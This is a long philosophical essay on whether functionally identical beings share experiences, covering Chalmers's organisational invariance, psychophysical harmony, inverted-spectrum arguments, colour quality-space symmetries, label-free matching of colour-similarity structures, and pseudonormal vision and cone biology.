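Chalmers argues both that zombies are conceivable and that functional isomorphs in our world have the same experiences. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián claims that Chalmers's reasons for these two views are in tension. Sebastián grants that the views don't directly contradict each other, because zombies need only be possible under some laws of nature, while organisational invariance is a claim about ours. The tension comes from panprotopsychism, which Chalmers ranks first among the alternatives to materialism that he considers, ahead of epiphenomenalism.

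Panprotopsychists hold that physics describes what particles do but not their intrinsic nature, and that this nature gives rise to experience when particles are arranged in the right way. They can then explain why zombies seem possible by saying that when we imagine a zombie, we imagine particles that behave like ours but have a different intrinsic nature. Panprotopsychists also hope to avoid making experience epiphenomenal.

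Suppose a surgeon replaces someone's neurons with silicon chips that do the same jobs but contain different numbers of particles in different arrangements. If the experience changes, organisational invariance is false. If it stays the same, the intrinsic nature of the particles seems to play no part in what the experience is like. A panprotopsychist could say that this nature only ensures that there is some experience, and that organisation determines what it is like. But we can then conceive of a world with the same particles, intrinsic natures and arrangement in which people's colour experiences are different. This weaker panprotopsychism does not deal with such cases, though panprotopsychism was supposed to.

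In his other argument, Sebastián imagines a world in which some particles have the intrinsic nature needed for experience and others lack it, although the two kinds cannot be distinguished by physical means. Marta lives there and has a headache. A surgeon duplicates the brain circuit responsible for it, using particles that cannot support experience, and installs a switch that connects either the original or the duplicate. Flipping the switch turns the headache on and off, but Marta notices nothing. Chalmers supports organisational invariance by arguing that such unnoticed changes are implausible. Panprotopsychists have to allow that these changes could happen, and no physical evidence could show that we do not live in Marta's world.

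The argument about silicon chips is harder to resist than the one about Marta. We do not usually abandon a generalisation just because a world with hidden exceptions would look the same to us. Sebastián replies that such worlds are relevant when the debate is about what physics leaves out, just as a world where the sun fails to rise is relevant when we discuss Hume's doubts about induction. Even if he is right, a dualist could give up panprotopsychism and keep organisational invariance and the possibility of zombies, by accepting a basic law that connects organisation to experience. But the dualist would still have to explain why the law makes our reports true.

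### Pleasure, pain and psychophysical harmony

In 1890 William James argued against epiphenomenalism on the grounds that harmful things such as burns tend to hurt, while beneficial things such as food tend to be pleasant. Natural selection can favour a feeling only if the feeling affects what an animal does. If feelings had no effects, as epiphenomenalism holds, burns could have felt pleasant as long as the animal still pulled its paw away.

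Cutter and Crummett, who credit William Robinson and Joseph Corabi with a similar point, reply that having effects is not enough. If pleasure made animals withdraw, selection would favour animals that felt pleasure when burned, because they would pull away. So selection can explain why burns cause whichever feeling makes animals withdraw, but not why that feeling is pain.

Hedda Hassel Mørch has tried to close this gap. She argues that if pain has any power, it must be the power to make someone try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett find this more convincing about trying than about bodily movement. They see no contradiction in a pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world.

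James's argument also tells us little about uploads, because it concerns animals whose feelings and behaviour evolved together. Engineers who copied those animals' functional organisation would get the same behaviour, but whether the copy also had the feelings would depend on laws that selection cannot change.

Cutter and Crummett call this match psychophysical harmony and use it to argue for theism. Pain gives us a reason to avoid it, and the brain state that accompanies pain makes us avoid it. Most conceivable laws linking brain states to experiences would produce no such match. They argue that harmony is therefore very unlikely if nobody designed the laws, and much more likely if a good God did. To illustrate, they suppose that theism is initially one tenth as probable as atheism and that harmony is 50 times as likely under theism. Given harmony, theism is then five times as probable as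 atheism.

One reply is that pain is bad only because we dislike it or tend to avoid it. Any state that played this role would be bad, so there would be no coincidence to explain. Cutter and Crummett respond by imagining a bodiless mind with exactly the same experience as a torture victim. Its experience would surely be bad, although it has no behaviour. This response is persuasive if such a mind is possible, but a functionalist who defines pain by its links to the body would deny that it is possible.

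Functionalists can also say that pain *is* the state that produces avoidance, so the two had to match. Cutter and Crummett answer that functionalism by itself implies only that pain is some functional state, not which one, so before we look at the evidence it makes harmony no more likely than dualism does. Their answer applies to functionalists who think we discover what pain is by investigation, but not to analytic functionalists, who think that the word "pain" already means a state with this role. Cutter and Crummett assume from the outset that such analytic views are false.

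Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, defends dualists in another way, by supposing that many possible worlds exist with different laws of experience. Only minds whose experiences seem fairly complete and accurate could take science or philosophy seriously, so it is no surprise that anyone who thinks about harmony seems to find it. Cutter and Crummett's objection to multiverse explanations in general is that our world has more harmony than thinkers need, since people whose pleasures and pains were swapped could still observe the world and reason about it.

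Pautz admits he has no good solution to the problem but is not drawn to the theistic one. He asks why we should not believe in a cheese-loving God, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who values good things in general is a simpler hypothesis. The size of the effect they claim also depends on how we spread probability over all conceivable laws, and there is no agreed way to do that. Their argument supports the claim that dualists have something to explain better than it supports the theistic explanation.

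Luck is less of a problem for swapped colour experiences than for absent experience. Cutter and Crummett point out that if someone's red and green experiences had always been swapped relative to ours, her word "reddish" would plausibly refer to the experiences we call greenish, so she would be right to say that a tomato gave her a reddish experience. Her comparisons between colours could still be wrong. If only red and orange were swapped, she would say that orange things look more like yellow things than red things do, when in her experience the red things would look more like the yellow ones.

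## Swapping colours without changing colour similarities

Swapping only red with orange makes some comparisons between colours false. A swap would keep them all true only if it replaced every colour with one that had matching similarities to the rest. Whether any swap can do this depends on how colour experiences are arranged, much of which psychologists have measured.

### Locke's violets and marigolds

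Locke imagined two men looking at the same flowers. Violets look to the first man the way marigolds look to the second, and vice versa. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they sort the flowers in the same way. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because "one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body". This did not trouble him, since his point was that neither man would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* include a similar passage that Nicolas Malebranche published about fifteen years before Locke's. Malebranche wrote that people born with eyes that saw as blue what the rest of us see as green would have learned to call it green, and would think they saw what everyone else sees.

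Locke attributed the difference to "the different Structure of our Organs". His two men may therefore behave alike without being functional isomorphs, and functionalists can accept that people who differ inside have different experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an argument against functionalism needs a stronger case, in which the two men also have the same functional organisation.

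Locke also did not say what happens to the other colours. A modern version of his case has to include them, because people can compare any colour with any other.

### A mapping that preserves every dissimilarity

Write d(x, y) for the felt dissimilarity between two colour experiences x and y, which is the distance between them in a quality space. A swap is then a mapping f of the quality space onto itself. Where most people have experience x, the inverted person has f(x). If she reports dissimilarities as she feels them, her reports will match everyone else's as long as every pair of experiences satisfies

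d(x, y) = d(f(x), f(y)).

A mapping that satisfies this condition and moves at least one experience is a symmetry of the space.

Suppose a creature has only four colour experiences, and they lie at the corners of a rectangle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. Red is 3 units from yellow and 4 from blue, so each diagonal is 5 units long. Let f swap red with green and yellow with blue. This is a half-turn of the rectangle, so every distance stays the same.

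Moving yellow directly away from red until they are 6 units apart puts yellow 5 units from green and about 7.2 from blue.

| Pair | Pair after the swap | Distances at first | Distances once yellow has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | Green and blue | 3 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
| Yellow and green | Blue and red | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| Red and green | Green and red | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Yellow and blue | Blue and yellow | 5 and 5 | 7.2 and 7.2 |

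After the swap, a creature that looked at a red thing and a yellow thing would have its green and blue experiences. It would say they were 3 units apart, while other members of its species would say 6.

No other rearrangement would work either. The distances between red and yellow, red and blue, and yellow and blue are now each unique. A mapping that preserves distances has to send each of these three pairs to itself, which keeps red, yellow and blue in place. Green must then stay in place too, so moving a single point has removed all the symmetries of the space.

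Treating dissimilarity as a distance is a simplification. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* cites repeated findings that people's similarity ratings depend on the order in which they see the two items. A hidden swap would have to preserve these order effects too, and this extra condition can only reduce the number of swaps that work.

### Why human colours are hard to swap

Colour scientists often arrange hues in a circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. These four are called unique hues because each has a shade that does not look like a mixture, whereas orange looks both reddish and yellowish. If someone's colours were shifted an eighth of a turn around the circle, they would see orange where others see pure red, and so see a mixture where others see none. A half-turn avoids this problem because it swaps each unique hue with its opposite, which is also a unique hue.

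But colours also differ in lightness and in saturation, which is how vivid a hue is. The most saturated yellows are much lighter than the most saturated blues. After a half-turn of the hue circle, an inverted person would therefore say, unlike everyone else, that the most vivid things she calls blue are lighter than the most vivid things she calls yellow. So Locke's swap, read as a half-turn, would be detectable in an otherwise normal person.

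In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the vision scientist Stephen Palmer asks whether two people have the same colour experiences when they look at the same things, and how they could know. In 1999 he had identified three swaps that avoid the problem with yellow. Each either leaves yellow where it is or exchanges light with dark as well as yellow with blue.

| What the swap reverses | A ripe tomato looks | A lemon looks | Snow looks |
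|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | Green | Yellow | White |
| Blue and yellow, black and white | Red | Dark blue | Black |
| All three pairs | Green | Dark blue | Black |

Other irregularities count against these swaps, such as differences in how many hues people can tell apart between neighbouring unique hues. The Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours, spaces red, yellow, green, blue and purple equally around a circle. Going from blue to red through purple therefore takes two steps, while the other neighbouring unique hues are one step apart. All three of Palmer's swaps map the range between blue and red onto a shorter one. Several purples would then have to look the same, so the inverted person could not tell apart some things that other people can.

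Brown is a problem for the two swaps that exchange yellow with blue. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems to be a different colour from yellow, but dark blue and light blue both look blue. Pink is a similar problem for swapping red with green, since a pale bluish red looks pink whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. People also describe red as warm and blue as cool, perhaps for reasons other than having learned to associate them with hot and cold things.

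The objection from unequal hue steps is the strongest of these, because experimenters can check which colours someone can distinguish without asking how she groups or names them. The objections from brown and pink are more open to dispute. A defender of one of the swaps could say that people find pink special only because they have a word for it.

Even a detectable swap might go unnoticed, because "detectable" means only that the inverted person would be disposed to name or sort some colours differently, perhaps in very subtle ways. We therefore cannot infer from the asymmetries that everyone we meet sees red as we do.

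### What the asymmetries prove

Bernard Harrison first raised this kind of objection to hidden inversion in 1967. It is a good objection to Locke's claim about people, but it assumes that an inverted person reports similarities as she feels them. A functional isomorph of a human being gives the same ratings as that human, by definition, whatever its experiences are like. If tomatoes looked green to it and lemons looked dark blue, its ratings would not reveal the difference, and they would be wrong about how similar the colours looked to it.

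*The scrambling theorem* proves that any one-to-one exchange of colours is logically possible, whether or not colour space has symmetries. To see how this could be true, suppose the creature whose yellow we moved has the half-turn swap, and a rule inside it produces the answer "6" whenever its green and blue experiences occur together. It will then agree with others of its kind about red and yellow things, even though its green and blue experiences feel only 3 units apart, and nothing in this description is contradictory.

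The paper concludes that conscious experiences are not identical with functional relations. But on the usual view this would follow only if such a swap were metaphysically possible too. The proof also leaves open whether functional relations cause experiences, so it does not conflict with organisational invariance, which is about the laws of our world.

Shoemaker and Block have another reply, which lets the inverted creature judge similarities correctly. They argue that they need only some possible creature whose colour space has a symmetry, whether or not human colour space has one. Shoemaker suggests a creature that sees only black, white and shades of grey. If we number these shades from 0 for black to 1 for white, and dissimilarity is the difference between the numbers, then the mapping f(x) = 1 − x preserves every dissimilarity. Block imagines people much like us who find it as natural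 to name light green as to name light red, and adds that we might produce such people by genetic engineering. He says a functionalist can hardly hold that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not.

Block's point is persuasive if functionalism is a theory of what experience is in general, because someone who defended functionalism only by pointing to brown and pink would be relying on a peculiarity of our species.

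In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) deny that there could be such creatures. They argue that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia they hold that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". They explain the character of colour experience by what the experience represents, and what it represents by its conceptual role. Someone with this kind of theory has reason to reject symmetrical spaces. In the original rectangle, red and green have exactly matching relations to the other colours. If a colour's role made it the colour it is, red and green would have to be the same colour, even though they are 5 units apart.

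However, anyone who rules out symmetrical spaces for this reason assumes that a colour experience's role alone makes it what it is, which Shoemaker and Block dispute. Shoemaker's greys seem to form a legitimate symmetrical space. A better reply would identify a feature of seeing in greys that must always distinguish the dark end from the light end.

A symmetrical creature does not show that organisational invariance is false. Because of the symmetry, a creature with swapped colours would still describe its experiences correctly, so its reports and comparisons would not count against the swap. But the laws of nature might not allow two such creatures with the same organisation to have different experiences. A law could give all such creatures the same quale whenever a certain kind of light reached their eyes.

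So far f has rearranged one set of experiences. The asymmetries don't rule out a different possibility, that someone might have colour experiences that are all unlike ours but have the same pattern of dissimilarities. Moving yellow in the rectangle doesn't exclude a second irregular shape with the same distances and unfamiliar colours at its corners. Palmer thinks that behavioural methods can determine what experiences are like "up to, but not beyond, the criterion of isomorphism", which means, roughly, that science can discover the relations between qualia but not what the qualia are like in themselves.

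### Comparing colour structures without labels

Experimenters can test whether colour experiences are related to one another in the same way in different people. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this with 93 colours in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. Earlier studies usually matched people's dissimilarity ratings by the colour on the screen, assuming that one person's experience of the red patch corresponds to another's. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and tested whether they could identify each colour from the pattern of dissimilarities alone.

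They used data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind and whose answers on a screening test were consistent with that. Most of the colour-blind participants were probably red-green colour-blind. On each trial, two coloured circles appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked. There are 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and fitted a quality space to each group's ratings.

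To match two groups they used a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Let D<sub>ij</sub> be the dissimilarity between colours i and j in the first group, and D′<sub>kl</sub> the dissimilarity between colours k and l in the second. A plan Γ spreads each colour of the first group over the colours of the second, with Γ<sub>ik</sub> as the share of the total that goes from i to k. Each colour starts with an equal share and must receive an equal share. The method looks for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

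Σ<sub>i,j,k,l</sub> (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

If the plan sends colour i to k and colour j to l, the sum includes a penalty when i and j are more or less alike than k and l. When the plan sends every colour to exactly one colour in the other space, it is a mapping f, and the sum is the average squared difference between d(x, y) in one space and d(f(x), f(y)) in the other. A sum of zero means the mapping preserves every dissimilarity.

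If we compare the four-colour creature's original rectangle with a copy of itself, leaving the colours in place and making the half-turn both give a sum of 0, so we could not tell from the sums which was right. Once yellow has moved, leaving the colours in place still gives 0 but the half-turn gives 2.5, so we would choose correctly.

With 93 colours there are too many mappings to check them all, so for each comparison Kawakita and colleagues ran 200 searches from different starting points and kept the plan with the smallest sum. They restored the labels only after choosing the plan, to see how often a colour's best match was the same colour. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups of each kind.

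| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The typical and colour-blind groups failed to match even though their ratings were fairly similar overall. In the example the researchers describe in detail, the correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities was 0.66. However, the colour-blind group rated reddish and greenish colours as similar, and this local difference was probably enough to prevent a match. The two groups used slightly different rating scales and screen layouts, but it is hard to see how that could have made the colour-blind group rate reds and greens as similar.

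The successful matches also suggest that human colour space has no close symmetry. If swapping red and green preserved dissimilarities almost perfectly, some pairs of typical groups should have matched with those colours swapped, yet all 20 pairs matched far better than chance. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 93 colours were only a selection, and an uneven selection from a symmetrical space could produce the same result.

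Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that two people whose structures don't match must have different qualia, but they say that matching structures don't guarantee the same qualia. So the experiment could in principle show that two people's experiences differ, but not that they are the same. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to commentators who read more into the study. He points out that if one person sees red differently from another, she sees every other colour differently too, and the structure of her experience could still be the same.

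We also can't learn about individuals from group averages. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each participant to match one person with another. People with normal colour vision do differ in some respects. In a 1968 experiment, Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to pick out the light that looked green without any blue or yellow in it, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres.

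### Children and language models

People might give similar ratings because they have learned the same colour words. To investigate this, a 2025 study by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?*, participants used a touch screen to rate the similarity of pairs from nine colours on a four-point scale, a task designed to need very little language. The pattern of ratings was nearly the same at every age and in both countries, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal over those years. For some pairs, ratings moved gradually towards the adult pattern as children got older.

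Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reproduced these gradual changes by adding random errors to adults' ratings, with more errors for younger simulated ages. A child who means to give the lowest rating can only err upwards, so random errors raise the average for pairs that adults rate near the bottom, such as red and blue. Bosten and Franklin conclude that the data give no evidence that perceived similarity changes with age. Their analysis accounts for the reported differences between children and adults without casting doubt on the broad agreement between the two groups.

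Their other criticism applies to the whole approach. Simple models of early visual colour signals can account well for patterns of similarity ratings. A match between two people's ratings might therefore be mainly evidence that their eyes and early visual pathways work alike. Someone who believed in hidden inversion could accept every result from these experiments, because an inverted person's eyes might send the same signals as anyone else's.

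A comparison with GPT language models in 2023 raised the same issue. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the matching technique to the models' colour judgements. Kawakita and colleagues (2025) say that the models' colour structure was strikingly similar to that of people with typical vision, and that the two could be matched without labels. They use the result to illustrate why matching structure is not enough, and do not infer from it that the models see colours.

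Language does not always yield such a close match. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same technique to compare people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two agreed on broad categories but not on individual items. *Alignment and Refinement* studies colour categories by comparing 21 neural networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language.

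If the GPT models have no experience, the result shows that a system can produce the right similarity judgements without having any qualia, but it does not show that two conscious beings whose experiences had the same structure could have different qualia.

### Whether a quale could be just a place in the structure

Structuralists about qualia think that colour experiences could not be swapped without changing the similarities between them. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences, such as being more like orange than blue. The asymmetry of human colour space makes this more plausible, since each colour may then have a unique set of relations. But a description that fits only redness may still not tell us what redness is.

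Palmer's view requires that two quite different sets of experiences could have the same relations among their members. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that this is not logically possible because nobody can coherently specify such a case. It is hard to say how a complete set of unfamiliar colours would differ from ours. But a person who had only ever seen greys could not specify the difference between red and green either, so failing to specify a difference does not show that there is none.

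Comparing different senses raises a more definite difficulty for the view that a quale is only a place in a structure of similarities. Shades of grey form a line from black to white, and loudness forms one from very quiet to very loud. With suitable units, the distances along the two lines could be identical. On this view, seeing a mid-grey would then be the same experience as hearing a moderately loud hum, but the two are nothing alike.

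Structuralists can answer that the structure considered is too small. Kawakita and colleagues propose adding comparisons across the senses. For example, people would generally judge a sound to be more like another sound than like a colour. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, likewise thinks the nature of colour experience depends on relations both inside and outside colour space. The link between red and warmth might be one of the outside relations. This answer is reasonable, but each addition makes the theory harder to distinguish from functionalism. Once the relations include everything that red leads a person to think, feel and do, a place in the structure is very close to a functional role.

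Structuralists also face a choice about symmetrical spaces like the original rectangle, where red and green have matching relations but are different experiences. They could agree with Kalderon and Hilbert that such a space is impossible. Or they could accept the space and deny that there is any fact about whether one creature's "red" corner is the same as another's "red" corner or its "green" one. Philosophers call this second option the Frege–Schlick view. It holds that one person can compare her own qualia, but comparing them with someone else's makes no sense, so neither inversion nor sameness between people is a real possibility.

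It makes sense to say that tomatoes look red to most people, so defenders of the Frege–Schlick view are in the awkward position of having to deny that the quale we associate with red is the property of being an experience of something's looking red.

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, Schoettle reaches a similar position from an example in which a person and her surroundings are physically identical every day, yet every day she says that the colours of everything have switched again. Schoettle thinks her words express a different proposition each time. He takes the case to support the view that similarity and difference are what matter when we represent colours, and that there is no redness apart from the particular things we call red. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualia could say that her qualia really do switch each day, so the example is unlikely to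 persuade anyone who does not already lean towards structuralism.

Structuralism implies that beings whose experiences feel alike and different in the same ways have the same qualia. Even if it were true, it would not establish organisational invariance, because a functional isomorph makes the same *judgements* of similarity as the original, but this does not guarantee that its experiences have the similarities it reports. In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) adopt the working hypothesis that the geometry of experience mirrors the geometry of the underlying brain activity. This hypothesis could help to provide that guarantee, since an isomorph with chips instead of neurons could preserve the geometry, provided that the relevant distances are between patterns of signals and not between chemical or electrical states.

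Oizumi and colleagues model hue with the rotations of a circle. They say the brain's representation has a symmetry when a change in the stimulus produces a corresponding change in the brain's response. This differs from the symmetry Locke needed because it can hold even when the felt distances between colours are uneven. Their theory predicts that hue forms a loop for everyone with similar sensory physiology. A rotated loop is still a loop, so this prediction could be correct even if one person experienced red where another experienced green. They leave open whether qualia are intrinsic or relational.

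## Inversion by changed wiring or changed surroundings

If one man saw green where everyone else saw red, we would expect to find a physical cause. Nida-Rümelin (1996) points out in *Pseudonormal Vision* that colour scientists studying the inheritance of colour blindness had already described a possible cause. Philosophers have imagined others, such as surgery on an adult's visual system or a move to a planet where everything has the opposite colour.

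### Two kinds of colour blindness in one person

Human colour vision depends on three types of cone, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina. Nida-Rümelin calls them R-, G- and B-cones. Each type normally contains its own pigment, which determines how strongly the cone responds to each wavelength of light. Let r, g and b be the average responses of the three types in one area of the retina. In the simple model she uses, the visual system combines them into two signals:

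- C1 = r − g
- C2 = g + r − b

The person sees some red when C1 is positive and some green when it is negative. C2 works the same way for yellow (positive) and blue (negative). The further a signal is from zero, the stronger the colour.

According to the theory of colour blindness that Nida-Rümelin describes, people who cannot tell red from green have the same pigment in their R-cones and G-cones. One gene puts the G pigment into the R-cones, and a different gene puts the R pigment into the G-cones. With either gene alone, the two types of cone always respond equally (r = g), so C1 is always zero. But a man with both genes would have the two pigments exchanged. His R-cones and G-cones would respond differently, so he could tell red from green.

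Suppose the light from an orange produces the responses r = 70, g = 40 and b = 10 in someone with normal vision.

| Pigments | r | g | b | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| G pigment in both R- and G-cones | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| R pigment in both R- and G-cones | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 130 |
| R and G pigments exchanged | 40 | 70 | 10 | −30 | 100 |

If the model is right, the orange looks reddish yellow to most people and greenish yellow to the man with exchanged pigments. He still calls it orange because he learned the word from people pointing at oranges. Scientists call such people pseudonormal. Nida-Rümelin cites a 1974 estimate by Piantanida that about 14 in 10,000 males are pseudonormal, but nobody had identified one. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, confirms that the condition has not been detected. The vision scientist Robert Boynton thought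 the reversed sensations would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

Nida-Rümelin's argument does not require anyone to have pseudonormal vision. She thinks philosophers need a very good reason to dismiss a hypothesis as incoherent or false when colour scientists take it seriously. Analytic functionalists have to say that nobody could see green while in a state with all the usual causes and effects of seeing red. Whether a pseudonormal man would be in such a state depends on whether red and green have different innate effects, for example on mood. If the experience of red were innately exciting and learning did not override this, he would find grass exciting, and a careful experiment could identify him. If there are no such effects, only an examination of his retina could. She concludes that the meaning of the word "red" cannot settle whether these effects exist, since we need experiments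 to find out.

### Classing cones by pigment or by wiring

Whether a pseudonormal man is a functional isomorph of other people depends on how we match his parts to theirs. We could class cones by their wiring, so that an R-cone is any cone that raises C1. He then responds differently to C1, because he says "red" when it is negative and other people say "red" when it is positive. On this matching his functional organisation is different, and a functionalist can accept that his experience is different too.

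If we class cones by pigment, his R-cones lower C1 instead of raising it. We can compensate by matching his −30 with another person's +30. Long-wave light then produces matching states of the red-green signal in both people, and those states lead each of them to say "red". If everything else about the two people also matches, organisational invariance implies that they have the same experience, so it would be refuted if his experience were inverted.

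Chalmers's definition requires only that some matching preserves all the causal connections, so this second matching would be enough. But it is hard to achieve at the level of neurons. Somewhere between the man's eyes and his speech, neurons would have to respond to a weak signal exactly as other people's neurons respond to a strong one. Learning colour words might give him the right speech without such an exact reversal of every neuron's effects. A pseudonormal man would therefore be a problem mainly for functionalists who describe the mind more coarsely than Chalmers does.

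Nida-Rümelin considers an opponent who defines cones by their pigment and concludes that whether a man born with exchanged pigments sees red or green is a matter of convention. She replies with the case of an adult whose pigments become exchanged. Colour scientists would expect him to report a drastic change, but on the opponent's definition nothing has changed, since grass still mainly stimulates the cones that now count as G-cones. This is a good reply to the claim about convention, but it does not show that a man *born* with exchanged pigments sees inverted colours. A functionalist would also expect the adult to notice a change, because the rest of his brain is still adapted to the old signals and grass now has the effects that tomatoes used to have. Someone born with the exchange has never had the other signals to adapt to.

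Her other reply is that when the man looks at a tomato, his brain is in the state that goes with seeing green in everyone else. Only the light that caused the state is different, and the brain has no access to that. She thinks it would be mysterious if the same brain state gave one person an experience of red and another an experience of green.

### Ross's objection

This second reply assumes phenomenal internalism, the view that a person's internal physical state fixes what their experience is like. Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, objects that some functionalists are phenomenal externalists, who think that what an experience is like also depends on the person's relations to things outside them. Many externalists hold that the red we see when we look at a tomato is a physical property of the tomato. They can say that a positive C1 registers this property in most people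 and a negative C1 registers it in a pseudonormal man, so the tomato looks red to all of them. Ross accepts that exchanged pigments are biologically possible, but argues that exchanged experiences follow only if we add internalism, which is a philosophical assumption.

Nida-Rümelin answered that anyone who rejects the scientists' description must offer another empirical theory that explains the data. She also said that vision scientists implicitly treat the quality of a colour experience as internal to the perceiver. In a follow-up with the same title, Ross (1999) replied that externalists already accept the scientists' theory of the two colour signals. They reject the assumption that the quality of the experience is internal, which Nida-Rümelin shares with the scientists and which, according to Ross, neither she nor they have defended.

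Ross is right that we cannot find out whether internalism is true by measuring pigments or nerve signals. But those measurements would not test externalism either, and he admits that externalists have yet to explain how a property of a tomato's surface helps make an experience feel red.

Externalism does not always rule out inversion either. The externalist Fred Dretske holds that an experience represents whatever it evolved to indicate. If a positive C1 evolved to indicate red, it would presumably still represent red in a pseudonormal man who is looking at grass. Dretske's theory would imply that grass looks red to him and that he is wrong about its colour.

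### What biologists have learned about cones

Nida-Rümelin's case depends on an R-cone being able to contain the wrong pigment, which later research makes doubtful. R-cones and G-cones are now usually called L-cones and M-cones, for long and medium wavelengths. Hadyniak, Hagen and colleagues (2024) say in *Retinoic acid signaling regulates spatiotemporal specification of human green and red cones* that the only known difference between the two types is which opsin, or pigment protein, they make. The genes for the two opsins lie side by side on the X chromosome and share a control region, so a cone uses only one of them at a time. According to *Intermixing the OPN1LW and OPN1MW Genes Disrupts the Exonic Splicing Code*, a 2021 review, rearrangements of these genes cause the common forms of colour blindness, and which gene a cone uses is random.

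None of this requires a gene that makes an R-cone produce the G pigment. A 2026 review, *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, defines each type of cone by the opsin it makes. If nothing else distinguishes the types, no cone can contain the wrong pigment, and the estimate of 14 in 10,000 loses most of its support.

L-cones and M-cones may still differ in ways that nobody has found. The genetic messages for their opsins are about 98% identical, which makes the cells hard to tell apart. *Cell Atlas of The Human Fovea and Peripheral Retina* puts them in a single group partly for this reason. Chance may not fully determine a cone's type either. Hadyniak and colleagues grew small pieces of human retinal tissue in the laboratory and gave some of them extra retinoic acid, a chemical made by the developing eye, from day 43 to day 130. By day 200, 98% of the L- and M-cones in that tissue were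 M-cones, compared with 13% in tissue without the extra acid. Giving the acid only until day 60, long before the cones started to make opsin, still raised the figure to 74%. So retinoic acid can influence a cone's type before the cone has any pigment, and it might also affect the cone's connections.

If only the pigment distinguishes the two types of cone, the visual system may have to learn from the cones' signals which are which. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, a modelling study from 2014, shows that an algorithm could work out how many types there were, and which type each cone belonged to, from the correlations between cones' responses to natural images. A visual system that learned this way would treat cones according to their pigments. Exchanging the pigments before birth might then leave C1 at +30, and even an internalist would have no reason to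 expect inverted colours. But something would also have to determine which type raises the signal and which lowers it. If chance determined this, people with ordinary pigments could differ in the way that pseudonormal people were supposed to.

Adding a pigment to an adult's eye might show whether the wiring can adapt. In 2009 Jay Neitz and colleagues used gene therapy to give two colour-blind male squirrel monkeys, Dalton and Sam, a pigment they had lacked since birth. Live Science's *Therapy Fixes Color Blindness in Monkeys* describes the two as seeing red within five months of the injections. Science News' *Monkeys get full color vision* says they could tell red spots from green ones as soon as their eyes made the new pigment.

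Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, disputes the claim that the treated monkeys could tell red from green. Before the treatment, the monkeys could find a red disc but not a green one on a grey background, and afterwards they could find both. Peli, following Cornelissen and Brenner, objects that nobody tested whether they could tell the red disc from the green one. Their brains may have kept treating the altered cones as M-cones that had become better at detecting long wavelengths.

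If Peli is right, the monkeys' brains treated those cones according to the old wiring, as Nida-Rümelin's case requires. If the monkeys learned to use the new signals differently, that would count against her assumption that the wiring stays the same. A 2020 review, *Plasticity in perception*, leaves open whether the monkeys relied on existing pathways or recalibrated them, and adds that nobody knows how the new pigment affects what colours look like. Peli similarly argues that even if a monkey had passed a perfect test of colour discrimination, we would have learned little about what it experienced.

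### Inversion within one life

A person whose colour experience changed could report the change, at least at first. Wittgenstein imagined someone saying that everything red looks blue today and everything blue looks red, and remarking on how cold the glowing coals look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker moved from this case to inversion between people by arguing that if someone's colour experience can differ from other people's for a while, such a difference could "exist throughout a person's career". Two groups of people might then have different sensations when they look at red things.

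Block fills in the steps with a story about surgery, which Ross retells in four stages:

1. A woman has normal colour vision.
2. Surgeons exchange her red and green signals. The next day, strawberries look to her as limes used to look.
3. Over the following decades she goes back to calling strawberries red, at first with an effort and then without thinking. She also comes to believe that they are red, but she remembers that they used to look different.
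4. Ten years later, amnesia removes her memory of the surgery and of how things looked before it. She now talks and thinks about colours just as she did before the operation.

If strawberries still look to her the way limes once did, her colours are inverted even though nothing she says or does reveals it. The case extends easily to someone whose colours have been inverted since birth. One obstacle is that human colours are unevenly spaced, so the inversion would show in how she compares them.

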